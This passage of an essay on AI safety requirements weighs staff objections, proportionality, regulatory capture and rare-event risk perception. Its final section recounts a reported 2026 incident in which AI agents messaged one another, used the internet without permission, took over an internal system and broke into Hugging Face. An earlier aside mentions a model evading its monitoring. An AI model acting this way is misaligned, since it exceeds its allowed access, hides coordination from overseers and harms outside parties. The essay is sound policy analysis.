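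Her examples concern products rather than safety rules, and people can support or oppose a safety rule on grounds of conscience. One engineer may believe that keeping a model closed deprives poorer countries of something they need, and may feel responsible if she enforces the restriction. Another may be troubled by a launch that a stricter review would have stopped. A company can often respect a sincere objection by moving the person to other work, which doesn't add to the risk others face as long as someone else does the job properly. Dropping the requirement for everybody would expose strangers to more risk because of one person's objection.

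### Suitable, necessary and not excessive

Courts in Germany, Canada and the European Union often use a proportionality test to decide whether a burden is justified. The measure must be suitable, meaning it helps to achieve its purpose. It must be necessary, meaning no lighter measure would work as well. And the remaining burden must not be excessive compared with the benefit. Company managers can use the same test, although nothing obliges them to.

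Suppose a developer wants to stop thieves from copying its most advanced model and proposes to record the screens of all 600 people in its research division throughout the day. Only 40 of them can open the files that contain the model. The recordings won't help catch thieves unless somebody reviews them. Even then, recording the other 560 people is probably unnecessary, since they can't copy files they can't open. For the 40, the company should ask whether it could catch as many thefts by logging every access to the files and requiring a second person to approve each copy. If it could, it should do that instead of recording screens. If the recordings would catch thefts that these measures would miss, the company has to weigh the loss of privacy against the harm a stolen model could do. It can reduce that loss, for example by recording only while the files are open and deleting the recordings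 after a month.

People who disagree about AI risk can apply much of this test before their disagreement matters. One engineer may put the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten and another at one in ten million, but both can see that recording the 560 protects nothing. They will disagree only when they have to weigh what remains.

The test is weak at the necessity step, because executives can nearly always say that a lighter measure would be slightly less effective. The final weighing therefore matters, since a tiny gain in security doesn't justify a large loss of privacy. But someone has to do that weighing, and the executives who want staff recorded may not be recorded themselves. Staff could reasonably ask that the same rule apply to any executive with access to the model, and that someone other than the rule's author hear complaints.

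### Pay, exit, contractors and small developers

Many AI researchers earn more in a year than most people earn in ten, and that pay often makes up for time lost to safety requirements. An engineer who spends four hours a week on safety forms during normal working hours loses some interesting work but no money. However, her pay makes up only for burdens that both sides knew about when they agreed on it. If the company starts recording her screen two years later, her agreed pay doesn't account for that loss of privacy. Money is also a poor remedy for legal exposure, and it does almost nothing for staff who object on grounds of conscience. The company could reduce the legal exposure by promising to cover the legal costs of staff who acted in good faith.

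Freedom to leave also weakens the claim, but only partly. An engineer who stays after learning about a rule shows that she prefers the job to the others open to her, but not that the rule is fair. González-Ricoy lists things that tie people to a job even in a healthy labour market, such as friendships at work, the need to search for a new post, and the advantages of seniority. Staff at a developer may also have shares they would lose by leaving early, or a visa that depends on their employer. A legal mandate also applies across developers, so staff can escape it only by leaving the kind of work it covers.

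Neither reply works well against objections from contractors. Developers often hire people through agencies, by the hour, to judge a model's answers or to try to provoke harmful ones. If a developer must check whether a model will produce abusive material, somebody has to read that material, and she may have no shares, no job security and nobody to complain to. If her contract pays by the task, every extra safety step can lower her hourly wage. A requirement that is a nuisance to a salaried researcher may be excessive for her, unless the developer pays for the time and limits how much of the material she sees. González-Ricoy distinguishes contractors who organise their own work from employees who take orders. A worker whose hours and tasks the developer controls is much closer to an employee, whatever her formal status, and has the same claim to be heard.

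Small developers also have grounds to object to the burden, because many safety costs don't shrink with the company. A $3 million testing programme adds one per cent to the cost of a model that took $300 million to train, but doubles the cost of one that took $3 million. Bengio and colleagues, responding to fears for startups, pointed out that SB 1047's cost threshold would have spared most small developers. Such an exemption is sensible as long as cheap models are less dangerous, which Newsom doubted. If a small company's model can help someone make a biological weapon, the company's size doesn't reduce the danger to the people at risk. The company could fairly ask for a public laboratory to run the test at a price it can afford, but not for permission to skip the test.

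## Expertise: what an objection reveals about a requirement

Expertise doesn't exempt an engineer from a legally required test, but she may be right that the test is useless. How seriously to take that evidence claim depends on what she knows about. She may know how to build models, how people at her company work day to day, or how AI systems fail and harm outsiders. Someone can know a great deal about one of these and very little about the others.

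### What staff know and what they don't

Researchers who train models are good judges of whether a requirement is technically possible. If a law made developers prove that a model contained no information about nerve agents, these researchers could explain that nobody can yet use a model's parameters to list all the information it contains. They can also tell whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. But developers also employ lawyers, recruiters and people who build payment pages, and few of them know more about these questions than an outsider.

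Many more of the staff know how the work gets done. Erik Hollnagel, a researcher on industrial safety, distinguishes work as imagined, which is what managers and procedure writers believe happens, from work as done, which is what people do when two instructions conflict, a tool breaks or a colleague is away. He argues that the two always differ, because no procedure can anticipate every situation and people have to adjust. Whoever writes a safety rule therefore has a partly inaccurate picture of the job, and may learn this from a staff objection.

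A rule Anthropic announced in November 2026 could create such a gap. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the state of the art. During the wait, staff may not use the model for research meant to improve the next generation, but they may use it for security and safety research if the company has found it safe for internal use, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Suppose an engineer uses the model to repair a data pipeline that the safety team shares with the team building the next model. She may not know which kind of research the repair counts as, and the executives who wrote the rule may not know that the teams share a pipeline.

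Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science, studied a case in which experts ignored this kind of knowledge. In 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl reactor onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, and the government stopped farmers from moving or slaughtering their sheep. Officials expected the ban to last about three weeks because their scientists had assumed that caesium would behave as it does in clay, which binds it. But plants in the peaty soil of the hills went on absorbing it, and the restrictions lasted for years on some farms. When scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would reduce contamination, the farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the hills would do poorly in the plots and spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given.

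The farmers' knowledge had limits too. Nobody can see caesium in a lamb, and a farmer with forty years' experience knew no more than his customers about what eating contaminated meat would do to a child. If he had called the ban unnecessary because his lambs looked healthy, his experience would have given the claim almost no support. An engineer who says that a review form requires a file that no longer exists is nearly always right. But if she says that nobody would get hurt without the review, she is making a claim about hospitals, power grids and criminals, and building models has taught her only part of what she would need to know.

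Some staff know about harm to outsiders because they investigate incidents, track misuse or try to provoke dangerous behaviour before a launch. People outside the company, such as accident investigators and those who run hospital networks, hold much of the rest of that knowledge. Long experience without an accident can't replace it, since people tend to underestimate dangers they have rarely encountered.

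### A survey of AI experts

Being an expert on AI doesn't make someone an expert on AI safety. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how closely the two kinds of expertise are related. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew four concepts from safety research and four from ordinary machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI risk.

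Many respondents knew little about the safety concepts. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard of it, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it at all, which doesn't match its own results.) People who knew the concept better were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

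The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and taking catastrophic risks seriously was weak, at 0.23, so familiarity statistically accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion (0.23 squared). Worrying about AI could also lead people to read safety research, rather than the reverse. Field asked respondents to read a short passage about AI and rate the statements again, and their ratings barely changed, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test of whether learning more changes people's views. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field belonged to. They knew the vocabulary and were worried, so a handful of them could have produced part of the correlation. About nine in ten of the people Field emailed didn't answer, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

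Familiarity with these concepts is also an odd measure of knowledge about harm. One of them, coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. A security engineer could investigate break-ins for ten years without coming across the idea. The most worried respondents, in turn, knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

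In Field's survey, only 17 per cent of respondents agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. People working in industry disagreed most strongly, averaging 1.86 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), against 2.14 for safety researchers. But they were also the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, averaging 3.57 against 1.57 for safety researchers. If that pattern holds among staff at large developers, an engineer who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated may still be content to do safety work.

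Those averages come from very few people. Field's percentages for each occupation can't come from 111 answers but do fit 86, which would mean 14 people from industry and eight safety researchers. It is unclear how many of the 14 worked for a frontier developer. Respondents also answered before AI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and no later survey seems to have repeated the questions about familiarity. These results don't justify a manager telling an objector that she would agree if she read more.

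### How far an objection should move a decision-maker

Suppose a regulator thinks, before hearing from staff, that a requirement has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful, meaning that it does more harm than good. She knows that staff object to 80 per cent of harmful requirements. She also needs to know how often they object to good ones to work out how much an objection should change her estimate.

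In a hypothetical set of 100 requirements like this one, 30 are harmful and 70 are good. Staff object to 24 of the harmful ones. If they also object to 60 per cent of the good ones, or 42, then 24 of the 66 requirements they oppose are harmful, so an objection raises the probability that a requirement is harmful from 30 per cent to about 36 per cent. If they object to 10 per cent of the good ones, or seven, then 24 of the 31 they oppose are harmful, and the probability rises to about 77 per cent.

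This calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(harmful | objection) = P(objection | harmful) × P(harmful) ÷ [P(objection | harmful) × P(harmful) + P(objection | good) × P(good)]

The vertical bar means "given". The rule is easier to use with odds. The regulator starts with odds of 3 to 7 that the requirement is harmful, then multiplies them by the rate at which staff object to harmful requirements, divided by the rate at which they object to good ones. In the example, 80 divided by 60 is about 1.33, which gives odds of 4 to 7. With the more selective staff, 80 divided by 10 is 8, which gives odds of 24 to 7.

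| Good requirements that staff object to | Probability of harm if they object | Probability of harm if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 36% | 18% |
| 30% | 53% | 11% |
| 10% | 77% | 9% |

If staff object to good and harmful requirements equally often, their objections don't help the regulator distinguish between the two. Staff silence can also be informative, provided that staff know about the requirement and feel free to complain. If staff who object to 60 per cent of good requirements do not object to a particular requirement, the probability that it is harmful falls from 30 to 18 per cent.

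Nobody seems to have measured these rates for AI staff. A company could estimate its own by checking how the last 20 requirements its staff opposed turned out. A regulator can look at other industries, whose forecasts of what safety rules would cost have often been too high.

A 77 per cent probability that the requirement is harmful may still not justify dropping it. Suppose that keeping a harmful requirement wastes $1 million of staff time, while dropping a good one does $10 million of damage to outsiders. The regulator should then drop the requirement only if the probability that it is harmful exceeds 10 in 11, or about 91 per cent. The threshold is lower if the requirement makes the model more dangerous, because keeping it would then hurt outsiders too. At 77 per cent, or even 36, it makes sense to spend $20,000 finding out whether the staff are right.

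### Many signatures, one reason

If one objection moves the regulator from 30 to 36 per cent, each further objection carries the same weight only if it is independent of the others. Suppose she questions ten engineers separately, and all ten object, having reached that view independently. She can multiply the odds of harm by 1.33 ten times, which brings the probability to about 88 per cent. If a hundred independent engineers all objected, the odds would exceed a trillion to one. No group of colleagues would justify that much confidence, because colleagues read the same articles and talk to each other.

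If all ten engineers object because of the same blog post, the regulator has heard only one argument. The probability stays near 36 per cent, or a little above it if some of them checked the post before agreeing. In the dispute over SB 1047, more than 130 startup founders shared a fear of being jailed for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener said the bill's criminal penalty was for perjury. Anyone who confirms this by reading the bill can set aside the fear for all of the founders.

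Large numbers of signatories still draw attention. IFP, an American policy organisation, opened a set of recommendations on automated AI research by citing the more than 1,300 employees who had asked the government for the means to control its pace. Lawmakers can reasonably take such a number as a sign that the question deserves their time. But the employees all signed the same text, so lawmakers would have to ask what each had seen at work to learn how many separate reasons they had for signing.

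A specific, checkable reason may outweigh many signatures. Suppose an engineer says, "The safety test runs on a version of the model without internet access, and we launch a version that has it." Her manager can compare the two versions in an afternoon. If she is right, the test misses what it was meant to catch, even if many colleagues have signed a letter praising it. People also seldom make claims that a colleague could quickly disprove, so her objection is some evidence of a problem even before anyone checks it. The remedy here is to test the version that the company launches, which makes the requirement stricter.

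### Salary, shares, deadlines and pride

Self-interest makes staff more likely to object to good requirements. An engineer may lose a bonus if a review delays her launch, or may have promised a customer a date. Anthropic went public in November 2026, in what The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* described as the biggest initial offering in history, so any employee who owns its shares can check their value daily. Professional pride matters too, since someone who has spent a year making a model safe may hear a demand for an outside audit as an accusation.

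An employee who stands to lose from a review may sincerely believe that it is useless. The decision-maker should still give her general opinion of the review less weight the more she has to lose. This doesn't apply to claims that somebody has checked. If her bonus depends on the launch and she says that the test uses the wrong version, somebody can compare the two versions, and her bonus won't affect the result.

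Statements people make against their own interests deserve more weight for the same reason. American courts apply this idea to hearsay, which they normally exclude. They may admit an unavailable witness's statement if it was so damaging to the witness that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true.

Suppose a proposed safety rule would delay an engineer's own launch. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that people in her position publicly support 40 per cent of the good rules that would delay them and only 5 per cent of the harmful ones. If a regulator starts out 70 per cent confident that the rule is good, the engineer's support should raise the regulator's confidence to about 95 per cent. Requests for stricter rules and requests for looser ones are therefore not equivalent evidence. Staff who complain that a rule is too strict often stand to benefit if it is loosened,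 whereas the 15 OpenAI employees who backed SB 1047 in 2024 contradicted their employer and asked for more work.

Sometimes people object against their own interest. A safety researcher who calls the test she runs worthless is putting her job at risk, so her objection deserves more weight than the same objection from a product manager. If she asks for more mandatory testing, however, she stands to benefit, because it would increase demand for people like her. Mynavi News reported that in the months before November 2026, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff into work such as safety and was moving more than 100 others. Supporting stricter rules may go against the interests of an engineer whose team is losing those people and serve the interests of the manager who is gaining them.

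### Self-selected, or mistaken

Critics reply that staff who ask for stricter rules were worried before they had seen anything on the job. At Anthropic this must be partly true. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Anthropic staff also made up almost half the launch-day signatories of the July 2026 letter. If someone takes a job because she thinks AI is dangerous and then signs a letter saying so, her signature may reveal little about what she learned there. An employee who joined to build products, and changed her mind after watching a model evade its monitoring, provides better evidence.

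Staff can also be sincere and wrong. Giving up a salary proves that someone believes what she says, but people have given up more for false beliefs. Field's most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so their worry may come partly from a poor understanding of how current systems work. As with objectors, the best response is to ask for a reason that someone else can check.

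David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI, has suggested that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who left with a public warning in September 2026, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). If Anthropic had arranged Coxon's departure, the resignation would no longer count as testimony against interest. But that claim needs evidence, such as a payment or messages planning the departure, because the resignation could have helped Anthropic's campaign without Anthropic having arranged it.

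### Amodei's call for binding rules

Companies' support for rules should be discounted as much as staff opposition to them. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law on the most advanced AI. Developers would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it, and they would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they approve, would test and audit the models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the access of an employee. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, so that AI could not go on improving itself without human involvement. The authorities could stop the training or use of a model whose safety measures didn't match its abilities.

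Amodei also said that Anthropic, acting on its own, had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Business Times reported that he called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The 14-day wait is part of the same programme, and for Anthropic's staff it is a mandate from leadership.

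The call came about two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. In commenting on an earlier Amodei essay, Lawfare, a publication on law and security, had advised policymakers to consider his views with "healthy skepticism" because he has a large financial stake in the subject. Amodei acknowledged in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic's support for regulation had led people to accuse it of regulatory capture.

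Sacks has made that accusation for over a year. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account in his favour, traces it to October 2025, when he said that Anthropic was using fear to win rules that would hurt startups. In August 2026 he predicted that mandatory testing before release would work like a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices where drivers queue for licences. In October he said that Anthropic had written a draft bill then circulating in Congress. The bill would regulate models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs), or individual calculations. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he conceded that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies".

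On the day Amodei's essay was published, David Sacks again objected to the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOPs to train, a hundred times the limit, so the rules would also burden smaller developers. A startup that trained a free model of that size a little further would presumably have to follow all the rules. "The regulatory capture could not be more obvious," Sacks wrote in a post quoted by OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion piece that agrees with him.

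Regulatory capture in the usual sense happens once a regulator exists. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. Sacks mainly describes something that can happen earlier, when a large company helps write a rule that its rivals can't afford to follow. Amodei's proposals could lead to either. An agency with the power to stop a company from training a model could use that power against newcomers, much as the Board did.

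Sacks's general charge is weak evidence, because he would probably have made it whatever Amodei proposed. It also deserves less weight because of his interests, since he made his career in startups and startup investing. But anyone with the draft can check the complaint about the threshold. The number has a precedent in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs poses a systemic risk. California's SB 53, however, uses 10²⁶ and puts its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If the draft in Congress has the lower threshold and no similar exemption for smaller developers, Sacks has found a real fault in it.

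### Telling sincere support from self-serving support

One test is whether a company accepts burdens before the law requires it to. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks has used this test against the AI companies, arguing that they don't need the government's permission to slow down. Anthropic partly passes. Its six-week delay is a real burden if training would otherwise have started in November, though outsiders have only the company's word for that. But its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the 60 days that Amodei wants as a legal minimum.

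The shorter wait could mean that Anthropic wants to impose on others what it won't do itself. It could also mean that the company will accept 60 days only if a law makes its rivals wait as long, since a developer that waits alone may lose its lead. That is a weaker excuse when a measure puts a developer at little competitive disadvantage. Anthropic let in embedded evaluators without waiting for a law, and any developer that says it wants them could do the same.

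The details of the law a company asks for are also evidence of its motives. A company looking for protection would want immunity from lawsuits if it followed the rules, and a federal law that cancelled stricter state laws. Amodei instead asked for companies to stay liable for damage caused by their own carelessness even when they comply, and for federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in many areas. Those requests are the best evidence in his favour, provided that Anthropic's lobbyists make them too. Sacks asked whether Amodei knew what his lobbyists were pushing for, and a company could answer that question by publishing every draft it sends to Congress.

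We also have to compare the law a company supports with the law it would otherwise get. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that Democrats had won both houses of Congress weeks before Amodei's essay and were due to take control in January. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and that safety experts complained that Amodei's plan wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances. A 60-day wait is a burden for Anthropic compared with no law, but far less restrictive than a ban. Support that a company gave when no law was likely is therefore better evidence of sincerity. In his September essay, Amodei pointed to testimony in favour of regulation that he gave the Senate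 in July 2023.

Guesses about who gains from a slowdown are weak evidence of insincerity. OhmyNews finds the timing of Anthropic's call for one suspicious because Google had just released Gemini 4, which some judged better than Anthropic's models. But if Anthropic had been far ahead, a critic could have said that it wanted to freeze its lead. Since self-interest could explain the call in either case, that explanation gives no reason to think the call was insincere. Stronger evidence would be Anthropic dropping a proposal as soon as its position in the race changed.

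Lawmakers could also offer Anthropic the same bill with an exemption like California's, and pay for public testing of small companies' models. A company that cared mainly about safety should accept, or explain which danger the exemption would allow. Anthropic might have a good explanation, since Newsom thought small, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones. If it refused without a good explanation, Sacks's charge would look much stronger.

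Who enforces the rules also matters. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory body for AI modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, and that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer a new expert agency. Sacks dismissed the proposed body as a government regulator in disguise, but if the companies did run it, they would find it easier to capture. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

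A company can support a good rule for a bad reason. If Anthropic supports mandatory outside evaluations because it hopes they will inconvenience a rival, an evaluator who finds that a model can help someone make a biological weapon still protects people just as well. Lawmakers need to judge a company's motives when it asks them to take a claim on trust, such as that small developers can afford the tests. They can check that claim by asking small developers what the tests would cost and hiring someone to review the figures, because small developers have a reason to exaggerate too.

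## Visibility of stakes: what staff can and cannot see from their work

An engineer with no shares and no deadline can still misjudge a safety requirement because she sees only some of its effects at work. She fills in the safety form every week, but if it prevents an accident, she doesn't notice. After a few years she knows exactly how much time the requirement takes and has never seen the harm it is meant to prevent, so she sincerely calls it pointless. Decision-makers who want to discount staff objections can argue that she would say the same about an excellent requirement.

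### Three incidents a year, and almost nobody who causes one

Suppose a developer has 3,000 staff, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a serious incident in any year. It should expect three incidents a year, and has only about a 5 per cent chance of a year without one. But the chance that a particular employee causes no incidents is about 99.5 per cent over five years, and 96 per cent even over a 40-year career.

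Now suppose the company introduces a requirement that takes each employee an hour a week, for 50 weeks a year, and halves the risk.

| Over five years | Without the requirement | With the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents the company should expect | 15 | 7.5 |
| Chance that a team of ten causes none | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| Chance that one employee causes none | 99.5% | 99.75% |
| Hours each employee spends on it | 0 | 250 |

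The company avoids seven or eight serious incidents. Every employee will notice the 250 hours, but none could detect the change from 99.5 to 99.75 per cent.

An engineer can learn very little about the danger from five years without an incident. If she began by thinking that an annual risk of 1 in 1,000 and no risk at all were equally likely, then by Bayes' rule those five years should lower her probability of the 1 in 1,000 risk from 50 per cent to 49.9 per cent.

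None of this shows that the requirement is worth having. It uses 150,000 hours of staff time a year to prevent one and a half incidents, or 100,000 hours for each. That is far too much if a typical incident exposes a mailing list, but well worth it if a typical incident shuts down a hospital network. Staff who say the requirement isn't worth the time may be right, but their own clean records are not evidence for that.

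The calculation also assumes that staff learn only from their own work. If a company told everyone about all three incidents each year, each engineer could learn from the experience of 3,000 people. Psychologists have studied whether reading about incidents affects people in the same way as living through them.

### Reading the odds and discovering them

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who had to discover them. Each of 100 students at the Technion, a university in Haifa, saw three of six pairs of gambles and chose one gamble from each pair. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked, getting one random outcome per press, before choosing one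 to play for real money.

One of the six choices closely resembles a safety requirement. Students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. The certain loss is like the weekly form, and the loss of 32 is like the accident. Of the students who read the odds, 64 per cent accepted the certain loss, compared with 28 per cent of those who learned them by pressing buttons.

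Across all six choices, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction we would expect if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight. One reason was that those who learned from experience stopped looking early, typically after 15 button presses in total, and 78 per cent of them saw the rare event less often than its true odds would predict. In the choice between losing 3 and risking a loss of 32, all 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than expected took the risk, compared with six of the 13 who had seen it at least that often.

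Students also gave more weight to recent outcomes. The second half of the outcomes a student had seen predicted 75 per cent of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59 per cent. If staff behave similarly, an incident from three years ago will have little influence on an engineer who has filled in 150 uneventful forms since.

Psychologists disagree about how much of this is a mental bias. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes a 2006 suggestion by Craig Fox and Liat Hadar that it comes from sampling error, because people who take small samples often haven't experienced the rare event. If staff have seen too little, a manager can show them the company's totals, but totals won't be enough if staff give rare events too little weight even when they know the frequency. In the choice between losing 3 and risking a loss of 32, sampling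 error seems to explain much of the gap. Among the 13 students who experienced the large loss at least as often as expected, 46 per cent took the risk, not far from the 36 per cent among students who read the odds, though 13 people are too few to settle the dispute.

The conditions in the experiment were very different from those at an AI developer. The students played for a few cents a point, and Hertwig and colleagues counted anything with a probability of up to 20 per cent as rare. Serious accidents at work are much rarer than that, so staff are even less likely to have experienced one.

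People who read about risks can also misjudge them. The students who read the odds chose as if rare events were more likely than they were. Averaged over the six choices, only 51 per cent of them picked the option with the higher expected value, compared with 41 per cent of the students who learned by experience. Legislators and the public know about AI catastrophes almost entirely from descriptions, so they may overestimate a danger that staff underestimate.

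### When the danger falls on someone else

Zohar and Erev (2007), in *On the difficulty of promoting workers' safety behaviour*, argue that in routine work self-preservation influences safety behaviour less than supervisors' pressure and rewards do. A factory worker may therefore remove her goggles even though she is risking her own eyes. They argue that people give too little weight to outcomes that come later, are rare or uncertain, or fall on others. After comparing successful and unsuccessful safety programmes, they conclude that the key is to reward safe conduct often, immediately and in a way that matters to the worker.

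An engineer who skips a check on an AI model faces all three problems, and the third is worse in her case than in the factory worker's because most of the people she endangers are strangers. But Zohar and Erev studied workers' behavior, and a worker who takes off her goggles may still think the rule requiring them is a good one. So their paper is better evidence that staff will neglect a sound requirement than that they will object to it.

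Colleagues may not correct each other either. In *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions*, Plonsky, Roth and Erev had 312 people play a repeated game in groups, designed to imitate behaviour in a pandemic. The researchers expected recklessness to spread from person to person, and in the basic version players clearly preferred the reckless option. If a team of engineers agrees that a check is unnecessary, they may have learned that from each other as well as from the same years without an incident.

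### Near misses that look like successes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that near misses often strengthen the false impression that quiet years create. A near miss ought to correct that impression, because it reveals a danger without causing the harm. They define near misses as events in which chance helped to avert a failure, and argue that managers tend to judge such events as successes and so feel safer, even though the calculated risk has not changed. To test this, they gave participants in one experiment the same data about failures and told only some of them about near misses as well.

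If one launch in 500 has a serious fault, 499 out of 500 skipped safety reviews will appear to have done no harm. So if a team launches a model without the review because the reviewer is ill, and nothing goes wrong, this is only weak evidence that the team didn't need the review, though the team may take it as proof.

A near miss can lead to complacency or to action, and much depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) examined this in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, which covers hazards such as hurricanes and a storm threatening an oil rig. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur underestimate the danger and take more risks afterwards. A company can influence that interpretation, for example by recording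 the skipped review as a failure of the process, whatever happened to the model.

### Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch, killing its seven astronauts. Hot gas had leaked past rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of the booster rockets. Engineers had known for years that gas sometimes damaged these seals, although the design did not allow for any damage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* why the flights continued. Each time the engineers found damage, they studied it, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. When the shuttle came back safely, that level of damage became the standard against which they judged the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

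She found that people had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and that engineers took part in the decisions to accept the damage. These findings make it harder to blame the disaster on managers breaking rules. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that cold weather would make the seals less reliable. They didn't have the data to prove it, and managers overruled them.

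The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. Hackaday's *Books You Should Read Feynman's Appendix to the Challenger Disaster Report* (2017) summarises his finding that people at NASA commonly argued a risk was acceptable because the shuttle had flown with it before and hadn't failed. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The high figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

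The shuttle's 24 successful missions before *Challenger*'s last could hardly have settled the disagreement, because they fitted both estimates. The chance that all 24 would succeed was 79 per cent on the engineers' estimate and almost 100 per cent on the managers'. By the end of the programme NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about one in 68, so the engineers had been much closer. NASA might have found this out sooner if it had collected the data needed for a numerical estimate. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, it failed to do so because official policy favoured engineering judgement over probability figures.

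*Challenger* is therefore an awkward example for people who want to discount staff objections. The engineers were closer to the daily work than the managers and thought the shuttle was more dangerous. They had never seen a shuttle lost either, but they had seen damaged seals. Early signs of an accident are much more common than accidents, so staff are much more likely to encounter them. Suppose the developer with 3,000 staff has 100 near misses for every serious incident. Over five years, half a per cent of its staff would cause an incident and 41 per cent would be involved in a near miss, though they might not recognise it as one.

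### What OpenAI's staff noticed before July 2026

In the Hugging Face break-in, staff both missed a danger and warned of one. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, in late May an internal team saw AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Another alert on 5 July led responders to discover that agents had taken over an internal system, which the responders shut down that day. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the agents' messages or realise why they mattered, and testing resumed on 7 July. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own models on 20 July, eight weeks after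 the internal team's discovery.

People who would discount staff objections can point to 27 June, when trained staff looked at a real sign of danger and let the test continue. They may have reasoned, as people do after a near miss, that the agents' odd behaviour had done no harm so far. They may also have had a better reason, such as confidence that the test environment would hold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes OpenAI as having missed several signals and failed to act on them. OpenAI wrote more mildly that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

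Hindsight does make the decision look worse. If the on-call team had received 50 similar alerts that spring and all had been harmless, stopping the test would have seemed excessive. But the team should also have considered how little a pause would cost. Suppose a day's pause costs $50,000 and a break-in does $50 million of damage. Staff should then pause whenever the chance of a break-in is above one in 1,000, even if 999 out of 1,000 such pauses prove unnecessary. Few people learn to judge such small chances from experience, so a company may need to set the rule for stopping a test in advance.

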